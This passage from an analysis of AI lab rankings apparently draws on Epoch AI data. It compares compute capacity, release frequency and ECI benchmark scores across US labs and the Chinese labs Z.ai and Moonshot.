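Release frequency is easier to check. Between January and mid-August 2026, the ECI data include 11 new models from OpenAI, seven each from Anthropic and Google, four from SpaceXAI and three from Meta. The number of releases has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the labs' best scores in August, compared with 0.6 for capacity. A lab that releases often has more chances to get a high score, and its best model is usually more recent. Frequent releases may also depend on enough compute to train and serve many models, so the two explanations overlap.

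Meta's position at the end of 2025 partly reflected the age of Llama 4 Maverick, which was eight months older than GPT-5.2 Pro. At the recent rate of progress, 14 points a year, that difference accounts for about 9.5 of the 22 points between them. First place also changes too often for a ranking by computing capacity, which changes slowly, to predict it. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much more than three months.

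### Chinese labs

None of Epoch AI's five labs is Chinese, and there are no comparable capacity figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers have much less compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

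According to its public accounts, Z.ai spent $192 million on compute in the first half of 2025, a yearly rate of $384 million. Anthropic spent about 18 times that yearly figure in 2025. If capacity was proportional to spending, and scores rose by 9 points for every tenfold increase in capacity, Z.ai should have been about 11 points behind Anthropic at the end of 2025. Its best model, GLM-4.7, was only 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, and 11 points ahead of Meta's best. Some of Z.ai's higher-than-predicted score may reflect training aimed at benchmarks or learning from other companies' models rather than better methods.

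Z.ai fits the pattern reasonably well, ranking sixth in capacity and fifth in capability. Adding it to the five labs lowers the rank correlation for the end of 2025 from 0.90 to 0.83.

Moonshot fits much less well. Its Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, placing the company third, ahead of Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the original five labs are probably the most compute-rich developers in the world, so Moonshot would rank no higher than sixth in capacity. Adding it lowers the July correlation from 0.7 to 0.43. But Moonshot is a biased choice because it stands out for doing so well with limited resources. Hundreds of small developers have little compute and weak models, and adding a random selection of them would raise the correlation again.
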